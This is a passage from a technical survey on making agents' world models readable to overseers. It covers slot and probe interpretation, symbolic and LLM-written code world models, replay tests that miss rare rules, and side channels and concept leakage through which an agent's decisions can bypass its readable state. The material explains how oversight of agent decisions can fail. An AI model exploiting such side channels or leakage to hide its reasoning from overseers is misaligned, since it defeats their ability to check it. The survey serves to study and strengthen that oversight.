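| DreamerV3 | Reconstructed image, predicted reward | All codes and the memory vector |
| SOLD, ObjectZero, COMET | Which part of the image each slot covers | The contents of the slot |
| STICA | The same, plus relevance weights | The 16 codes of each slot |
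| OC-STORM | Outlines of objects that a person chose | Object features and whole-image features |
| FIOC-WM | Which objects interact | What each type of interaction means |
| DLPWM | Position, depth, scale and transparency | The visual features |
| AXIOM | Position, colour, size, current motion, predicted path | What a type number stands for |

A slot's mask is the easiest thing to check, because a person can lay it over the image, but it may not match what a person would call an object. In the cube task, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that the robot arm shared a slot with its own shadow. If an overseer takes the centre of that mask as the arm's position, the estimate will be off by an amount that depends on the lighting.

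Models like DLPWM represent position explicitly, but a labelled number can still be wrong. In DLPWM, the particle position for a cube changed near contact although nothing had touched it, so anyone reading that position would have concluded that the cube was moving.

To see a predicted path in a slot model, a person has to decode the predicted slots into masks at each step and follow the centre of each mask. The decoder was trained on slots from real images. A predicted slot may differ slightly from any real one, and the decoder can then draw a convincing object in the wrong place. A simple check is to compare past predictions with what happened, which an overseer should do separately for the frames around contact.

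Reading any other property from a slot requires a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the gripper is holding the cube. Someone labels a few thousand frames as "holding" or "not holding", trains the probe on some episodes and tests it on others. If the gripper is empty in 95% of the frames, a probe that always answers "not holding" will be 95% accurate, so the overseer should check the accuracy for each label separately.

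Even a very accurate probe shows only that the slot contains the information, not that the policy uses it. The probe may also have learned a related cue, such as the cube's height, and would then be wrong about a cube resting on a box.

### Rewards over named variables

Tamassia and colleagues make something like a probe a permanent part of the world model. Their Neurosymbolic World Model, or NeSy-WM, keeps DreamerV3's unnamed state but adds a network that predicts a few named variables $s_t$ from it, such as the agent's coordinates. The predicted reward depends on these variables alone:

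$$p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) = \sum_{s_t} p(r_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_t \mid z_t, h_t).$$

A person writes the first factor as a rule, and the second is learned. Suppose the agent earns a reward for reaching column 3, row 2 of a grid. If the model gives a 90% chance that the agent is in column 3 and an 80% chance that it is in row 2, the predicted chance of a reward is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$. To move the goal to column 5, row 1, a person only has to edit the rule. The agent can then search for a plan with the new reward, or train a new policy in imagination, without taking any steps in the new task. This is called zero-shot transfer. DreamerV3 can't do it, because its reward predictor is a network that has only learned the old goal. Tamassia and colleagues report that their approach generalizes better than purely neural models.

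The method assumes that the world works the same way in both tasks and that the variables cover everything the new reward depends on. If the variables include only coordinates, for example, a task cannot require the agent to face north.

It also depends on the variables having the right names. If the model learns them only from the reward for one goal, the training signal can't distinguish the other squares from one another. The model could swap two of them and predict just as well. The error would show only when someone put a new goal on one of the swapped squares and the agent went to the other. The safest remedy is to supply the true coordinates for every state the agent visits during training. Another option, which needs fewer labels, is to supply them only for some places, as sensors in a few rooms of a building would. The model may then predict those places even when the agent is elsewhere,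 so Tamassia and colleagues add a penalty for overconfident predictions.

Under the formal definition, NeSy-WM has a bottleneck for the reward but not for the action. A person can read and change which outcomes count as success. If the agent plans by search, the person can also follow the predicted coordinates along the chosen path. But a policy trained in imagination picks its actions from the codes and the memory vector, so the coordinates don't explain its choices.

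## Writing the world model as code or planning rules

In the model by Tamassia and colleagues, a person can edit the rule for the reward, but a neural network still predicts where the agent will go. When the whole world model is a set of planning rules or a program, an overseer can also read why it predicts that a cup will end up in a drawer, and can fix a wrong prediction by changing a line. People used to write such models by hand. A language model can now write one for a board game for well under a dollar, so the main difficulty is now checking whether it is correct.

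### A two-step plan by hand

Planning rules date back to STRIPS, a planner that researchers at Stanford Research Institute wrote for a robot around 1970. It describes the world as a set of true predicates, and any predicate missing from the set counts as false. An operator lists the predicates an action requires, those it makes false and those it makes true. Two operators for a household robot could look like this:

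```
pick-up(x, y)
    requires:  on(x, y), hand-empty
    deletes:   on(x, y), hand-empty
    adds:      holding(x)

put-in(x, d)
    requires:  holding(x), open(d)
    deletes:   holding(x)
    adds:      in(x, d), hand-empty
```

An action is possible when the current set $s$ contains everything the operator requires. The next state is then

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{deletes}) \cup \text{adds}.$$

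Suppose the cup is on the table, the drawer is open, the robot's hand is empty, and the goal is to have the cup in the drawer.

| Step | Predicates that are true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | on(cup, table), hand-empty, open(drawer) |
| pick-up(cup, table) | holding(cup), open(drawer) |
| put-in(cup, drawer) | in(cup, drawer), hand-empty, open(drawer) |

The plan works because the row above each action contains everything that action requires. If the drawer starts shut, and opening it takes an empty hand, the robot has to open it before picking up the cup. A planner finds that order by searching through possible sequences of actions. Most planners take operators written in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

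An overseer can check such a plan line by line before the robot moves. But an operator changes only the parts of the predicted state that it lists. If the drawer sticks and the robot's pull shakes the cup off the table, the predicted state still has the cup on the table, and the next step sends the hand to the wrong place.

### Where predicates and operators come from

Somebody has to choose predicates such as "the drawer is open" and work out how a robot can tell when they are true. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, derived them from the skills a robot already has. The robot runs each skill many times and learns the set of sensor states $I$ from which the skill can start and the set $E$ in which it ends. If the ending doesn't depend on the starting point, the robot can follow skill $a$ with skill $b$ whenever

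$$E_a \subseteq I_b.$$

If opening the drawer always leaves a gap of 20 to 30 cm, and putting a cup in takes at least 15 cm, the second skill can always follow the first. If opening sometimes leaves only 10 cm, the planner can't rely on that sequence. Konidaris and colleagues proved that a planner can decide whether a sequence of skills is feasible using only symbols for the set of states each skill can start from and the set it can end in. These symbols have no names, like the states of a quantized network.

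LatPlan, which Asai and Fukunaga introduced in 2018, learns a planning model from images. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small code and reconstructs the image from it, and forces every entry of the code to be 0 or 1. From pairs of images taken before and after a move, it learns how moves change the bits, and later versions express these changes as PDDL operators. An ordinary planner searches over the bits, and the decoder turns each state in the plan back into an image. LatPlan solved sliding-tile puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi. The images make the plan easy to follow, but readers usually can't interpret a single bit. The planner also treats two images of the same scene as different states if noise flips a bit in one of their codes.

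In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) used a grammar to build more readable predicates for robots. Their system starts with measured object properties and the few predicates that state the goals. It generates candidates such as "the gripper's opening is below this value" and keeps a set that lets a planner solve the training tasks quickly.

VisualPredicator, by Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), extends predicate invention to images. Each predicate is a short Python function that may ask a vision-language model a question about part of the picture, such as whether a cup is upright. The robot tries plans, and the vision-language model proposes new predicates that could separate the failures from the successes. Two successors followed in 2025. *From Pixels to Predicates*, by Athalye and colleagues, uses the vision-language model to propose a large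 pool of predicates, then selects a small subset useful for planning. ExoPredicator also learns processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating in a kettle. All these predicates have plain names, which helps an overseer a lot if the vision-language model answers correctly.

A language model can also write the operators from a description in plain English. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this on 103 planning domains. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote each domain in one go, the text was 82.8% similar to the reference, but only 45.5% of the domains would load in a planner. Agent2World adds an agent that looks up missing facts on the web and two testers, one that writes unit tests and one that tries to carry out tasks in the finished world. With these additions, 93.1% of the domains loaded, though similarity to the reference fell slightly, to 81.0%.

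Agent2World had the most trouble with preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action can be taken. Its F-scores were 87.2% for predicates, 68.2% for effects and 63.7% for preconditions. Most of its improvement over the one-shot method seems to come from getting more domains to load. If a domain that doesn't load scores zero, as is apparently the case, the average precondition score among loadable domains was about 74% for the one-shot method and 68% for Agent2World. This doesn't mean that Agent2World's testing did harm, because the extra domains it got to load are probably harder. A missing precondition is a serious error for an overseer to overlook, because the plan then contains a step that the robot can't carry out.

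### From recordings to a program

Operators are awkward for anything that involves arithmetic, such as a bouncing ball. A code world model is an ordinary program, usually in Python, that computes the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish it from a language model that predicts the next state itself. With a code world model, the language model is only the author, and the program gives the same answer every time. The usual procedure has five steps:

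1. An agent plays for a while, often at random, and records every state, action, next state and reward.
2. A language model reads some of these records, usually with a description of the rules, and writes functions for the legal actions, the next state and the reward.
3. A test script replays the recorded transitions through the program and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. The language model receives the mismatches and error messages and repairs the program. This repeats until everything matches or the budget runs out.
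5. A planner searches the finished program for good actions.

In a hypothetical game of Pong, the lower wall is at 194 pixels. The first draft of the code adds the ball's speed to its position, so it predicts that a ball at 192 moving down by 4 will reach 196. In the recording, the ball is at 192 again, now moving up. The language model uses this mismatch to add a bounce to the code. A lookup table of all the recorded transitions would also match the recordings without containing any rule, so designers hold out some recordings for a second test.

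The first systems of this kind date from 2024. WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, learns while it acts. It keeps a tree of candidate programs and chooses which to repair partly at random, favouring those that explain the data well or have had few repairs. It also prefers programs in which the agent can reach a reward, which leads the agent to test whether it can. GIF-MCTS, by Dainese and colleagues, uses tree search to write the program. At each branch, the language model generates more code, improves a program that predicts wrongly or fixes one that crashes.

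PoE-World, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the single program with many small ones. Each little program $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ for every possible next value $x'$ of an object property, and the model multiplies them:

$$p(x') \propto \prod_i p_i(x')^{w_i}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are fitted to the recordings. Suppose one rule, "a falling player moves down 4 pixels", gives a 90% probability to moving and 10% to staying. Another, "a platform stops the player", gives 5% to moving and 95% to staying. With equal weights of 1, the player stays with a probability of 68%. Doubling the platform rule's weight raises that to 98%. Each rule is short and easy to read, and the model can express uncertainty. But as with NUDGE's weighted rules, when dozens of rules contribute to a prediction, no single rule explains it.

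*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied the five steps to ten two-player games, four of them invented for the study so that the language model could not have seen them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules and five recorded matches for each game. For the five games without hidden information, it produced a correct program every time. The planner then ran 1,000 simulations before each move. In all five games, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and it played about as well as the same planner running on the real game code.

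For some games, the language model also wrote functions that estimate how good a position is. The recordings don't include correct values to check these estimates against, so Lehrach and colleagues ran a tournament between several functions and kept the winner.

### Hidden cards and hidden variables

In poker, a planner needs a program that applies the rules correctly, but it also has to guess the opponent's cards. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires one more function for games with hidden information. Given a player's observations, this function must produce a complete game history, including the hidden deal, that fits them. Lehrach and colleagues test a function like this by replaying the generated history through the world model and checking that it produces the same observations.

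Passing that test shows only that the guess is possible. A function that always assigns the opponent the same legal card would pass, but the planner would never account for the other cards.

The table gives the accuracy on fresh games when the recordings used for writing the program included the hidden cards.

| Game | Next state predicted correctly | Hidden history fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% |
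| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% |

Gin rummy has a scoring phase with many steps, and the language model didn't produce a correct version of it in 500 calls. (The paper's text gives 79% for next-state accuracy in gin rummy, but the figure used here is the 74.6% in the paper's table.) When the recordings left out the hidden cards, the share of fitting histories fell to 67.4% in Bargaining and 9.5% in gin rummy. The agent still did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro in every game in that setting, and with the fuller recordings it fell behind only in Hand of war. The gin rummy comparison is weak evidence of the agent's skill, since Gemini often forfeited.

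Atari games hide information in another way, because their object lists leave out features such as platform edges and the walls in *MsPacman*. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one complete program for such a game, with explicit priorities for cases where several rules apply at once. Because prompt space is limited, they select transitions in which something unusual happens, such as a contact or an object appearing, and list only what changed. They also supply a file with the game's objects, controls and layout.

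Dong and colleagues' test holds an action down for several frames in both the program and the real game, and counts a prediction as correct only if the player ends up on exactly the same pixel in both. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game about fetching a key, Mind-Studio correctly predicted the results of 48.7% of the actions the planner chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. They ran PoE-World without its own planner, which was too slow to finish, so this comparison covers only its predictions.

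The better predictions didn't help the agent get any further. Dong and colleagues tested five language models as planners, and each planner reached the same number of the game's eight subgoals whether it used Mind-Studio, PoE-World or a language model predicting in text. Qwen3-Coder reached five, and still reached only five when it could look ahead in the real game. Claude 4 Sonnet went from five to eight with the real game, so greater accuracy can help, but none of the learned models was accurate enough to make a difference.

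Dong and colleagues also compared pairs of models across all four of their games. The model with better predictions got a better result in 16 of the 56 cases, a worse one in 12, and tied in 28. They report that it did at least as well in 44 cases, but that count includes the ties, and 16 of the remaining 28 is not much better than chance.

### Why accuracy per step misleads

Li and colleagues cite work in which language models predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in text worlds such as simulated households. If errors are independent and any error spoils the rest of the forecast, the chance that a 20-step forecast is entirely correct is

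$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

A program with 99% accuracy per step would get through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. The gin rummy program, with 74.6% accuracy per step, would get through ten steps without an error about 5% of the time.

The arithmetic also assumes that all errors matter equally, which can be even more misleading. A program that predicts the first 99 moves of a 100-move game correctly but then predicts the wrong winner is 99% accurate. A program that makes one harmless clock error per game has the same accuracy, but only the first program would lead a planner to pursue the wrong outcome.

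### Models that pass every test and lose

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a case of this kind to measure the damage. The game is a chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, played on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. In the original game, if both generals were still alive after 100 moves, the result was a draw. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more material.

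Random players rarely reach move 100, and the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Competent players get that far much more often by every figure in the paper, though the figures don't agree well. The paper gives 27.5% in one measurement and 43% in another, and also states that the tiebreak decides about half of all competent games, which would be impossible if only 27.5% reached move 100.

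The main experiment compared two hand-written world models, identical except that one lacked the tiebreak. Both players used the same tree search with 600 simulations per move, and a referee applied the true rules. When both players had the correct model, the player under test scored 0.495, counting a draw as half a win. It scored 0.404 when its model lacked the tiebreak. Each score comes from 2,400 games, and the 95% interval for the difference of 0.091 runs from 0.065 to 0.117.

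A hand-written model isolates the effect of the missing rule but doesn't show that the usual procedure would produce such a model. Aguilar Martín therefore had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a description that omitted the tiebreak and 20 from a complete one. Only programs that predicted every sampled transition correctly went on to play.

| World model | Passed the replay test | Score | Loss against a fair match |
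|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, no tiebreak | – | 0.404 | 0.091 |
| Written from incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 |
| Written from complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 |

Nine programs passed without the tiebreak, all on samples in which it never decided a game. In ten other runs, the sample did include a game decided by the tiebreak, and none of those programs passed. The test was therefore reliable whenever the sample included such a game.

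The damage comes from the difference between random play and planned play. A missing rule that decides a share $r$ of random games escapes a test of $N$ such games with probability $(1-r)^N$. If the omission costs $\kappa$ in play, the expected harm is

$$\kappa\,(1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 0.0253$, a test of 40 games misses the tiebreak 36% of the time, and a test of 180 games misses it about 1% of the time. For a rule ten times rarer, reaching the same 1% miss rate would take about 1,800 games. But the planner steers towards the part of the game where the model is wrong. The model without the tiebreak agreed with the true game on more than 98% of the states its own search visited, so even a test on those states would show high average accuracy despite the error.

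An overseer can catch the error by replaying competently played games. When Aguilar Martín added such games, accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.9996. That drop is enough to reject the program if everything must match, but not if the threshold is 99.9%.

Showing the language model examples of the missing rule didn't repair the program. With 54 real examples and up to 12 rounds of repair, accuracy stayed at 0.959 and the tiebreak never appeared in the code. With 120 artificial examples, from positions that can't occur in play, the larger GPT-5.4 model produced a program with accuracy of 0.004. When the description stated the tiebreak, the smaller model coded it correctly on the first attempt and scored 0.53. These repair results come from one program per condition and 30 or 40 games each, so only the overall pattern is informative.

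The function that guesses hidden information can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon and a wrong guessing function that produced no mismatches in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games. A player using this function then lost every match, where a fair result would have been 0.5. Replacing one random game with one played by a reliable planner produced four mismatches, so the function failed the test.

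All this evidence comes from cases where somebody left rules out of the description or Aguilar Martín built in errors. On small games with complete rules, programs that passed the replay test were also correct on the states that planning visits. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. So a replay test on random games is good evidence when the description is complete. A robot's designer can rarely be sure the description is complete, so the test needs to include recordings of the robot's own planned behaviour, especially in rare, high-stakes situations.

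### Does a capable agent need a written world model?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small grid games in which the agent gets no rules and has to work out the controls, the mechanics and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions with what people needed at their first attempt, and 100 means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much a code world model contributes. An earlier agent of Rodionov's had combined several techniques, and the new study added them one at a time:

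- The text agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable agent must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and a planner.
- The simplification agent additionally receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification agent also gets a fixed program structure and scripts that replay all its recorded moves. Every cell of the predicted 64 × 64 grid has to match the recording.

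All four agents can write and run Python, so the text agent can use short scripts. The table shows the average score over the 25 public games, with one attempt at each. The last two rows come from a follow-up that tested only two of the agents, with a slightly improved setup.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
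| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

A program alone didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the executable agent did worse than the text agent at both effort levels. The verification agent did best in every comparison, but it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text agent. Its lead may come partly from the ready-made program structure, since Rodionov introduced that structure and the replay scripts together.

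The choice of model mattered much more. The average over the four agents rose from 34 in the top row to 73 in the fourth. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text agent completed all 183 levels using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

Each agent attempted each game only once, so the smaller differences mean little. In one game, the verification agent scored 4.76 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, although it had reached 100 with a weaker model. One such failure lowers the average over 25 games by almost four points, which is more than the verification agent's final lead over the text agent in the same row.

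The public games were also available before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these models may have encountered them in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps other games semi-private to avoid this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% on those games around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

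Rodionov's scores on the public games aren't directly comparable with these. The two Astra results fit a pattern in which a strong model's score depends heavily on the software around it, though they don't test the value of a code world model either.

With GPT-5.4 at extra high effort, Rodionov's verification agent completed 138 of the 183 levels without receiving any rules, so a model from the same family as the one in Aguilar Martín's repair tests can clearly infer rules from experience. Rodionov's agents could choose their own experiments and often worked for hours, whereas Aguilar Martín supplied a fixed set of examples and allowed a few rounds of repair. This is a likely explanation for the different results, though nobody has tested it.

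The verification agent's program is useful to an overseer even where the text agent plays almost as well, because a person can run the program and compare its predictions with the recordings, while a written description can be vague enough to fit almost anything. But the program doesn't fully explain the agent's moves, because Rodionov's setup doesn't require the language model to act on its planner's output.

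### What these systems assume about perception

Nearly all the results for code world models start from an already extracted state. Lehrach and colleagues work with the states and observations of a game library. Aguilar Martín's programs receive a Python dictionary with the board and the player to move. Mind-Studio reads most of its objects from the Atari's memory through OCAtari, and its file of game facts can include wall coordinates taken from screenshots. Rodionov's agents come closest to raw perception because they must find the objects in a grid themselves, but they still receive the exact value of every cell.

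In *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a game world in a program, and a video model turns that state into realistic images. The system never has to recover the state from camera images, as a robot would need to.

Exact replay tests are especially sensitive to bad perception. If a detector gets the state right in 90% of frames and its errors are independent, the states before and after an action are both correct only 81% of the time, so a perfect program could fail on up to 19% of the recorded transitions. The language model would be given these mismatches and might change code that was already correct. Accepting predictions within a few pixels would prevent most of the false mismatches, but in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, a few pixels can determine whether the player catches the ladder or falls.

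## Checking that decisions pass only through the readable state

An overseer learns little from even an accurate state if the agent decides by other means. Suppose two robots collide, and each keeps a readable estimate of where the other one is. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) suggests comparing the two estimates to find which agent was wrong. This works for the agents it describes because their actions depend only on such estimates. It fails if a robot also acted on a hidden vector computed from its camera image (a side channel), or if the variable called "teammate's position" carried other information and the robot was reacting to that (leakage). The two problems need different tests because an agent can have a severe case of one and be free of the other.

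### Why designers leave a path around the state

Designers usually add a side channel because the named variables leave out something the agent needs. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained teams of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Their agents predict concepts such as whether an opponent is in range, which opponent to chase and what strategy the attackers are following. Some also have a residual, a layer of unnamed numbers that passes further information from the observation to the action.

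With only those three kinds of concept, two defenders won 23% of simulated games against two attackers. Adding a residual of 23 numbers raised the win rate to 51%, though it varied widely between the two training runs. Adding the opponents' positions and orientations as named concepts instead of the residual raised it to 83%. The residual therefore gave about half the improvement that naming the missing variables did.

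A side channel can also make up for a selector that is too simple. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) give the example of a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts fully determine the answer, but a weighted sum of them can't express it, so a model with a linear last layer has to get the answer through its side channel. Choosing a more readable selector can therefore make an agent rely more on its unreadable side channel.

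BlendRL, by Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, puts a whole second policy beside the readable one. A neural network chooses actions from the pixels $x$, weighted logic rules choose actions from the object list $z$, and the agent mixes the two:

$$\pi(a \mid x, z) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.8, and the network gives punching a probability of 90% while the rules give it 10%, the agent punches with a probability of 74%.

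BlendRL's network is meant for quick, precise movements that are hard to write as rules. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human 100, BlendRL scored 474 in Kangaroo and 95 in Seaquest. NUDGE, which uses only logic rules, scored 112 and −4, and a pixel agent trained with the same kind of algorithm scored 26 and 15. SCoBots, which have no side channel around the readable state, scored 150 and 52, although some of the rival systems' scores come from earlier publications. Shindo and colleagues deliberately withheld some facts from the language model that wrote BlendRL's rules, such as that the player can punch monkeys, so the scores don't show how much a network would add to a complete set of rules.

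BlendRL can use readable rules to set the weighting between its neural network and its logic policy. In Kangaroo, these rules favour the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close and the logic policy when nothing is around. An overseer can therefore see when the network has most of the control, but those are the moments when the player is in danger. For those moments, BlendRL provides a map of the pixels that influenced the network, but the map doesn't explain why the network acted as it did.

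Language-model agents can have an even wider side channel. In Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 experiments, the agent writes a program that simulates the game, but the language model picks every ordinary action itself. The verification agent's workspace contains a script that predicts the result of each planned action, carries it out and abandons the plan if the prediction was wrong, but no prompt mentions the script and the controlling software doesn't enforce its use. Rodionov didn't test an agent that has to act on its planner's output, so it is unknown how closing this side channel would affect performance.

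### How much of the decision goes through the residual

The tag agents used whitening, which removes linear correlations, to try to keep the residual from duplicating the concepts. A later experiment with image classifiers shows that whitening guarantees little. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) replaced a trained model's concepts with the true ones, then with those of a randomly chosen other image, and finally replaced its residual with a random one. They measured accuracy after each replacement. The table shows the results for classifying 200 bird species, a task for which the concepts are sufficient.

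| Model | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Plain residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Whitened residual | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Residual with mutual-information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The model with a plain residual is still 75% accurate when its concepts describe a different bird, so an overseer who read those concepts would have learned almost nothing about why it chose a species. A test that only corrects the concepts would miss this problem, because accuracy then rises from 79% to 93%. Whitening helped only a little. The last model did better because its training penalized mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent and so also covers non-linear relationships.

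In a second dataset, the concepts were deliberately incomplete. They identified only one of 20 broad categories, each containing five classes, so even perfect concepts would allow only 20% accuracy on their own. The model with the penalty reached 60%, the same as the model with a plain residual. Replacing the penalized model's concepts with random ones lowered its accuracy to 8%, and replacing its residual with a random one lowered it to 11%. The model needed both, so an overseer could still read only part of the reason for each answer.

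Debot and Marra therefore measure reliance on the side channel directly. They replace its content with values that don't depend on the current input and calculate the share of predictions that stay the same. By the statistical bound they use, 1,000 independent test inputs are enough to estimate this share to within about 4.3 percentage points. Frames from one game resemble each other, so testing an agent would take many more than 1,000 frames. They can also penalize changed predictions during training. They report that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels.

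### A variable that says more than its name

Leakage can occur even when the wiring is perfect. Imagine a household robot whose state contains one number, the estimated probability that a drawer is open. It was trained to get the drawer right and to stop when a person is near, and it has settled on these values:

| | Nobody near | Person near |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Drawer shut | 0.20 | 0.05 |

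With a threshold of 0.5, the variable is always correct about whether the drawer is open. But the policy can also use it to detect people, stopping whenever the value is above 0.9 or below 0.1. An overseer who sees 0.95 would naturally read it as greater confidence that the drawer is open.

Joint training encourages this. The encoder and the rest of the model learn together by reducing

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{task}},$$

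where $L_{\text{concept}}$ penalizes wrong concept values, $L_{\text{task}}$ penalizes poor performance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. If $\lambda$ is small, the model gains more by storing useful information in a variable than by keeping the variable faithful to its name. The tag agents learned from a combined objective of this kind, so even those without a residual could have leakage.

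The early experiments were on image classifiers. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that a model can predict a concept accurately while using parts of the image unrelated to it. In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that probabilities and other continuous values can carry information about the task or other concepts to the final stage.

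Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show that ordinary accuracy scores can be a very poor test for leakage. They compared pairs of models with nearly identical scores, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column shows how far the resulting accuracy fell below that of a final stage trained on true concepts.

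| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number table, probabilities | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Number table, unbounded scores | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| 2D shapes, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| 2D shapes, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

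The last model scores perfectly on both accuracy measures but loses two thirds of its accuracy when given the correct concepts, because its final stage had learned to use information in the concept values other than the concepts themselves. Raising $\lambda$ reduced this leakage in these experiments but never eliminated it, and very high values hurt task performance.

### Leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues define a score for each concept that compares its predicted value $\hat c_i$ with its true value $c_i$:

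$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about it in bits, and $I$ is the mutual information, meaning how many bits of that uncertainty a variable removes. In the drawer example, suppose all four situations are equally likely and $y$ is whether the robot should stop. The true state of the drawer is independent of $y$, so $I(c_i, y) = 0$. The predicted value determines $y$, removing the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score, ICL, measures in the same way how much more information the predicted concepts carry about each other than the true ones do.

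The average CTL score correlated with the accuracy lost when using true concepts, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight test settings. In every setting, this correlation was higher than the one for an older leakage score. CTL is therefore a useful warning, but it does not measure exactly how a model will respond to corrections.

Other papers measure leakage differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on predicted concepts and another on the true ones, then scores the gap between them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use an information-based measure and warn that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best achievable from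 the true concepts.

This last definition also applies to agents. In the four-state ring of Raman and colleagues, an agent that knows only whether its state's number is divisible by 3 can collect at most 9.1 reward on average. If an agent without memory collected 9.5 through that concept, the extra reward could only come from leakage or a side channel. In larger environments, nobody knows the best return that a given state allows, so this comparison is rarely possible.

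A low leakage score doesn't rule out a side channel. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the CTL and ICL scores to four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. On CTL, a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leaked little because encoding extra information in them would not have improved its predictions.

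These scores come from tests on tables and images, and apparently no one has published measurements of them in a reinforcement-learning agent. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that uses concept bottlenecks in agents, still lists leakage among its open questions. The closest work on agents is *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which penalizes mutual information between an agent's named beliefs and its residual. This penalty discourages the beliefs and the residual from duplicating information, but it doesn't measure what is hidden in the beliefs themselves.

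The tag experiments offer some indirect evidence against heavy leakage. When the simulated agents without a residual were given true concepts, their win rate rose from 83% to 84% with two robots per team and from 78% to 86% with five. Heavy leakage would probably have caused a drop. However, Parisini and colleagues caution that although a drop is a sure sign of leakage, the lack of one does not rule leakage out.

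### Is some leakage acceptable?

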